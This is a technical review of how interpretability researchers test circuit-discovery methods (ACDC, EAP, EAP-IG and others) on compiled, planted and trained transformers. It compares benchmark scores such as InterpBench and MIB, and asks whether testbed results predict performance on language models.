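The axioms also leave the researcher a lot of discretion. The low replacement errors depend on writing an artificially strong activation into each neuron that should be on. Without this, the final answer changed for 13.5% of puzzles with the simple reading and 24.9% with the trees. In a second test, on a model that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, the result depended on how the researchers defined equality between internal states. A well-known interpretation matched perfectly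 when they treated two states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the same interpretation had a 100% error rate for one step.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Two people may describe the same mechanism in different words, so it would help to know whether two networks work alike without first describing either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

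Nobody can check every network, so the method uses a sample. It makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its parent or the other model. If the two models work alike, each result should occur about half the time. The score, called congruity, runs from 0, when variants are always closer to their own parents, to 1, when the parents are indistinguishable.

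The researchers tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each program. Transformers with the same program had high congruity. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A graded score suits this case because sorting upwards and sorting downwards can count as the same algorithm or different ones, depending on how much detail matters.

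On the two-name task, congruity between trained language models averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. The agreement is not fully independent, because the method requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and that information came from the same studies.

Comparing circuits directly can be unreliable. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. The two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads when the program chose the top ten by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when it chose at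 random among heads with equal scores. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance.

Ties can create false agreement. Suppose 50 heads tie for ten places in both models. If a program always takes the first ten on the list, the overlap will be complete, while two random selections of ten would share only two heads on average. A testbed that scores a method by its overlap with the true circuit could have the same problem if the method gives many components equal scores.

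Some of Sheng and Fu's findings held up better. Further training on proofs that combine several rules helped most in models whose circuits for those proofs had the most extra components compared with the circuits for single rules. In the sparse model, ablating these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but mostly did not affect accuracy on simpler ones. A claim about the effect of an intervention like this is easier to test than a claim that two models have the same circuit.

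### Scoring predictions about interventions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call for researchers to separate four questions that are often confused: whether a network contains some information, whether it uses that information, what each component computes, and how the components work together. They also recommend treating the level of description, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis, and checking which parts of an explanation still hold when conditions change. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may produce different features even when each set as a whole covers the same region of activation space.

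The paper offers principles but no scoring rule. One of its examples suggests that a rule should require each claim to specify the intervention. Temporarily silencing a song area in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately, while permanently destroying it causes problems from which the bird recovers. "This area is necessary for singing" is therefore too vague to mark right or wrong without knowing which intervention is meant.

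A fair score would ask whether the method's answer makes the same predictions as the known mechanism under interventions stated in advance. If *M* is the known mechanism and *M̂* is the method's answer, the score would be

(1/*n*) Σ [*M̂*(*x*, *I*) = *M*(*x*, *I*)],

where the sum runs over *n* combinations of an input *x* and an intervention *I*, and the bracket is 1 when the two predictions agree within a stated tolerance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the error of an explanation in much the same way, as its average error over a declared set of questions about the network.

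The paper's example shows why the set of interventions matters. A network copies its input *X* to two components, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, *A* alone, *B* alone and the two together are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since *A* and *B* are interchangeable. But if researchers force *A* to 1 when *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, while a circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way, leaving only the full circuit.

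Marking *A* alone as half right is therefore fair if the method was supposed to find everything that can affect the output, but unfair if it only had to find a sufficient set of components. In the second case, the best answer is that either component will do, and a good marking scheme would give that answer full credit.

This standard would change some earlier experiments' scores. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler wrote a program that used a different instruction in place of an absolute value. That program would count as correct, because the two instructions never differ on the values that occur. The claim that a transistor exists to run Donkey Kong would still be wrong, because it leads to false predictions about other programs that need the same transistor. A sparse autoencoder that merged two features into one latent would lose points, because changing that latent would change both features,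 while the true mechanism can change them separately. For the 6502, researchers would have to state in advance whether they were scoring against the wiring or against perturbations.

People choose the list of interventions, and a lenient list can let almost any description pass. If the only swap allowed in the XOR network replaced both hidden units at once, a false account of either unit would never be tested. Publishing the list before running the method would help, as would including interventions on components the method left out, inputs it had not seen, and networks with random weights.

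Builders who know every part of a system can predict the result of any intervention on the list. The builders of a planted circuit can predict the result of swapping whole components, but not always of other changes, such as setting a component to zero. The builders of a planted behaviour can predict only the effect of changing the input.

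## Whether scores on known systems predict scores on trained models

A method's score on a testbed matters mainly because it might predict how well the method works on trained models. Circuit discovery is the best place to check this, since researchers have scored its methods on compiled transformers, planted circuits and ordinary language models. The evidence is mixed. A few findings hold on all three, but one method that did badly on planted circuits did well on language models.

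### Four ways to search for a circuit

Circuit-discovery methods treat a network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. They compare an ordinary input with a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with different names, and look for the edges that account for the change in the answer.

- **ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It replaces the activity on one edge at a time with its value on the corrupted input. If this moves the output less than a threshold *τ* further from the full network's, ACDC deletes the edge for good. When either of two edges would be enough, it deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other.
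- **Subnetwork probing** learns a number between 0 and 1 for each component, which sets the mix of ordinary and corrupted activity. Training rewards the network for behaving as before and penalises it for every component it keeps. A variant learns a number for each edge instead.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of replacing each edge from *u* to *v* as (*a*′(*u*) − *a*(*u*)) · ∂*L*/∂*a*(*v*), where *a*(*u*) and *a*′(*u*) are *u*'s outputs on the ordinary and corrupted inputs, *a*(*v*) is *v*'s input, and *L* measures performance. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.
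- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and ordinary inputs. It is the recommended default in the software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Compiled models and hand-found circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC and adapted subnetwork probing to find circuits. It tested both methods on two Tracr models, including `frac_prevs`, and on three circuits that other researchers had found by hand in language models.

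ACDC did poorly on both Tracr models when it substituted activity from corrupted inputs. When it substituted zeros instead, it recovered the circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. A likely reason is that the compiled programs depend on token positions, which are the same for every input, so swapping activity between inputs can't reveal the edges that carry them.

Anyone choosing a method from the results on compiled models would zero components. That is a poor choice for planted circuits, where zeroing a component outside the circuit often changes the answer. The lesson from compiled models therefore fails even on the next most realistic testbed.

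The results on hand-found circuits were better but uneven. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-found circuit. It beat subnetwork probing on this task and on indirect object identification, but its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs and performance measure. It also tended to miss components that make the right answer less likely.

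Conmy and colleagues warn that the people who found these circuits probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. A check of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit in *InterpBench* supports this. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which isn't in the hand-found circuit even though swapping it changed nearly every answer.

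*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP and found that it matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This surprised the researchers because EAP only approximates the replacements that ACDC carries out. On the third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the approximation was also poor: EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of the replacements. The comparison with hand-found circuits is hard to interpret because those answer keys are so uncertain.

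### ACDC ahead on planted circuits

The correct circuit is known with more certainty when it has been planted, and the order of ACDC and EAP reversed in tests on planted circuits. *InterpBench* ran five methods on its 16 main models and calculated each method's AUROC for ranking the edges. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first method beats a randomly chosen score from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

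| Comparison | *p*-value | Chance that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and plain EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| ACDC and subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| ACDC and subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. In the last two rows, ACDC's advantage over EAP-IG is slightly larger than its advantage over subnetwork probing on edges, but only the advantage over subnetwork probing is statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

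This can happen if the test pairs two methods' scores on each model, because a tiny advantage on nearly every model then counts as significant. The paper names a different test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but the published *p*-values fit a paired test. The smallest is 0.000031, or 2/2¹⁶, for plain EAP against subnetwork probing on edges. A paired test gives this value when one method does better on all 16 models.

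The paper also concludes that EAP-IG is "as good as" ACDC on these tasks, which is too strong a claim because 16 models aren't enough to rule out a modest difference. ACDC isn't always the best choice either, since every method except plain EAP beat it on the model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

### Small gradients and the failure of plain EAP

*InterpBench* looked for a reason for plain EAP's poor scores and found that the planted models had very small gradients. The paper suggests that this may come from training the models until they passed every check perfectly. If so, plain EAP lost points because of how the testbed was made.

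The choice of performance measure probably made this worse. On 14 of the 16 tasks, EAP used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model prefers the right one by *d*, measured on the scale of its raw output scores. The loss is then

*L* = ln(1 + exp(−*d*)), with slope −1/(1 + exp(*d*)).

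Suppose replacing an edge's activity changes *d* from 10 to −10, which raises the loss by 10. EAP multiplies the slope at *d* = 10, which is only −0.000045, by the change of −20 and predicts a rise of 0.0009. EAP-IG instead uses the average slope along the path from 10 to −10, which is −0.5, and predicts the correct rise of 10.

EAP is used only to rank the edges, so small gradients matter only if they are smaller on some inputs than on others. Here the slope is about 2,600 times as steep at *d* = 2 as at *d* = 10. EAP averages its scores over many inputs, so the few on which the model is least certain can dominate the ranking.

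Syed and colleagues had already described an extreme version of this problem. If *L* measures how far the output has moved from the original network's output, it is at its minimum before anything changes, so every gradient is zero and EAP can't rank anything. They avoided this by using task-specific measures, such as the model's preference *d*, whose slope doesn't shrink as the model puts more probability on one answer.

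### Scores on trained language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. These models have no known circuits, so the benchmark scores faithfulness instead:

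*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)].

Here *m* is how strongly the model favors the right answer over the answer that fits the corrupted input, *N* is the whole network, *C* is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the whole network does.

Mueller and colleagues measure *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. They compute two scores from the curve of *f* against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that lower the score of the right answer can make a circuit's output favor that answer more strongly than the full model's does. The second, called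 the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. It is lowest when circuits behave like the model, so it suits a researcher who wants to explain the whole mechanism.

The benchmark also includes one planted model, which performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task. The table compares it with three of the trained models on that task.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: distance | Llama 3.1: distance |
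|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact replacement of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| EAP, replacing with learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
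| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

(Information flow routes keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges, much like subnetwork probing. A dash means that the researchers did not run the method, usually because it needed too much time or memory.)

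Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG between inputs first on average across all the tasks. Plain EAP also does well, and on the planted model it scores about the same as that version of EAP-IG. The benchmark uses the preference *m* rather than cross-entropy as its performance measure, so EAP's good scores fit the explanation that the choice of measure caused much of its earlier failure. But there is only one planted model, and a random ranking scored 0.44 on it when the expected value is 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

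The table doesn't include ACDC or subnetwork probing, so it has no result to compare with the clearest one from the 16 planted models, that ACDC beats subnetwork probing on components.

The later rankings in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) leave a similar gap. Three teams submitted new circuit-discovery methods to the same benchmark. One team combined several existing methods and raised the area under the curve for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG between inputs. Another improved its circuits by removing edges that helped on one sample of inputs but hurt on the next. None of the new methods has a score on the planted model, so these gains in faithfulness may or may not come from finding more of the true circuit.

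### How far the rankings agree

The ten methods in the table, leaving out the random ranking, can be put in order for each model. The correlation between two orders is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column leaves out exact replacement because its scores are unusually erratic.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Planted model and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
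| Planted model and Qwen 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Across all ten methods, the ranking on the planted model predicts the ranking on Qwen better than the ranking on GPT-2 does, but it does not predict the ranking on GPT-2. When exact replacement is excluded, the rankings on the two trained models agree closely with each other and only loosely with the ranking on the planted model. Ten methods, several of them variants of EAP, are too few for precise estimates.

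The scores also measure different things, which could explain some of the disagreement. The planted model's column measures whether a method found the right edges, and the others measure faithfulness. EAP with average values has a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary EAP on the planted model but scores far lower on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected it to do worse on trained models because they test every circuit with values from corrupted inputs, which favours methods that use the same values to find circuits. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the replacement values reversed the ranking of methods. The planted model's answer key doesn't depend on which replacement values are used.

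Exact replacement measures the effect that EAP only estimates, yet it scored 0.28 on the planted model, well below random. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so the ranking must be systematically related to the circuit, but in the wrong direction. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. Neither explanation seems enough to account for a score so far below random.

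Some findings hold for both the planted and the trained models. Methods that score edges usually beat methods that score components or neurons, partly because the evaluation counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes component-based circuits look large. Attribution patching also scores neurons better when it uses integrated gradients.

SAEs did worse than supervised probes on synthetic data, and they also did badly on trained models. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for features that hold a chosen variable, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. In the language model Gemma 2, a method trained to find that variable predicted the effect of swaps 77% of the time, averaged over layers. Selecting raw dimensions of the activations scored 63%, and selecting SAE features scored 51%.

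But the chosen variables are hypotheses about what the models compute. For two-digit addition, the variable was whether to carry a one, and every method scored at about chance on Gemma. Either the methods failed or Gemma has no such variable, and without ground truth we can't tell which from the scores.

A method's results can also vary a lot between trained models. One method in the shared task scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues list its distance as 0.02 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and 0.57 for Qwen, where a random ranking gets 0.72. A testbed can't predict how a method will do on trained models in general if the method's results vary this much between two of them.

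### How ACDC behaves on planted and ordinary models

A testbed could instead show that a method behaves much the same on testbed models as on ordinary ones. The *InterpBench* researchers tried this with ACDC, using compiled, planted and ordinarily trained versions of the same small transformers. At a range of thresholds, they set every component that ACDC rejected to its average activity and measured the remaining accuracy. They then compared the models' accuracy curves.

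| Version compared with the ordinarily trained model | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|
| Compiled | 0.57 |
| Planted, with penalties for leaks | 0.80 |
| Planted, without those penalties | 0.86 |

(These are averages over five tasks.)

The planted models behave more like ordinary models than compiled models do, including in a comparison on 11 tasks. ACDC also tended to find circuits more easily in compiled models.

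This is limited evidence of realism. Accuracy generally falls as ACDC removes more of a network, so even rather different models will have correlated curves. The ordinarily trained models were tiny and learned the same toy tasks, so the comparison shows that planting a circuit changes a small model less than compiling one does. It doesn't show that either kind of model resembles a language model. It also doesn't test whether ACDC would still outperform other methods on the ordinary models, since those have no known circuit to check the results against.

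The leaky models, trained without penalties, came closest to the ordinary ones, but the researchers consider the difference between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support a claim. If the difference is real, making the answer key more reliable also makes the models slightly less realistic.

### The worst-case argument

*InterpBench* calls its benchmark "a worst-case analysis", on the expectation that a method that fails on it will also fail on the best language models. The phrase is slightly confusing because the argument relies on the planted models being easy.

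The argument works only if language models have every difficulty that the testbed has, and very small gradients may be a problem only in the testbed. Language models can't predict most text with certainty, so cross-entropy usually gives them useful gradients, while a planted model trained to perfection may have almost none. This fits the results for plain EAP, which did badly on the 16 planted models but found circuits for the indirect-object task that are among the most faithful on GPT-2 and Llama. Exact replacement also appears to be an exception, since it had the worst score on the benchmark's planted model and the best on GPT-2.

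The claim that a method that fails on these models won't give *faithful* results on language models is too strong, but these cases don't refute the argument completely. A faithful circuit isn't necessarily the true one, so EAP could be finding circuits on GPT-2 that reproduce the behaviour by other means. And exact replacement did badly on Qwen, as expected from its planted score.

EAP's failure was still useful because researchers can learn from its cause when to be careful with the method. A language model can also give one answer a very high probability, for instance on easy prompts. Researchers could not have learned when to avoid EAP from a ranking that placed it last among five methods.

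Researchers disagree about how much a better testbed could settle. In an online discussion, one of the benchmark's creators asked why the field doesn't simply require methods to reveal the mechanism in models where it is known. Researchers would then only have to build one sufficiently realistic model, instead of ruling out every possible source of error in a method. The creator still thought this could work with better execution.

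The researcher on the other side of the discussion agreed that such work is valuable but pointed out a dilemma. Builders who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. The dilemma may be solvable, but until it is, researchers can't just try to raise scores on planted circuits the way developers raise scores on language model exams.

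The second position seems closer to the evidence so far. Finding a planted circuit is only a proxy for finding an unknown one, whereas a language model that answers an exam question correctly has done what the exam is meant to measure. Someone tuning methods to do well on the 16 planted models might have abandoned EAP, or spent time adapting it to tiny gradients that language models seldom have.

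### What a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a testbed result should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher gives a new method a 50% chance of working on trained models. Suppose also that 80% of methods that work on trained models pass the testbed, along with 50% of methods that don't. These numbers are invented for illustration. After a pass, the probability that the method works is

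(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%.

After a failure, the probability is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 29%. The failure lowers the estimate by 21 points and the pass raises it by 12, which agrees with the common view that failures on testbeds are more informative than passes.

That pattern depends on the two pass rates, which depend in turn on how closely the testbed resembles the target:

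| Testbed | Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst-case argument is exactly right | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| The example above | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Less like the target | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Unrelated to the target | 65% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Penalises good methods for an artefact | 40% | 50% | 44% | 55% |

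As the testbed grows less like the target, both results become less informative and the estimate returns to 50%. In the last row, a failure slightly *raises* the estimated chance that the method works on the target. Something like this could happen with gradient methods if everyone tested them on models with hardly any gradient.

Using several testbeds helps if they give misleading results in different cases. At the rates in the example, two independent passes would raise the estimate to 72%, and two independent failures would lower it to 14%. Most planted circuits come from compiled programs, so results on compiled and planted models aren't independent, and a second result from the same programs should count for less.

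The benchmark's scores on the indirect-object task allow a rough check of the invented pass rates. Here, a method works if its distance on GPT-2 is below 0.1, and it passes if its AUROC on the planted model is above 0.7. Of the ten methods, five work and five don't. Four of the five that work pass (80%), as do three of the five that don't (60%). At these rates, a method that passed would have a 57% chance of working on GPT-2, compared with 33% for one that failed.

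With the same cut-offs, every method that fails on the planted model also fails on Qwen. All three methods that work on Qwen pass, but so do four of the seven that don't. Two methods scored 0.71 on the planted model, so a slightly higher pass mark would change these figures. "Working" here means producing faithful circuits on one task, because nobody knows which of the ten methods found the right circuit in either language model.
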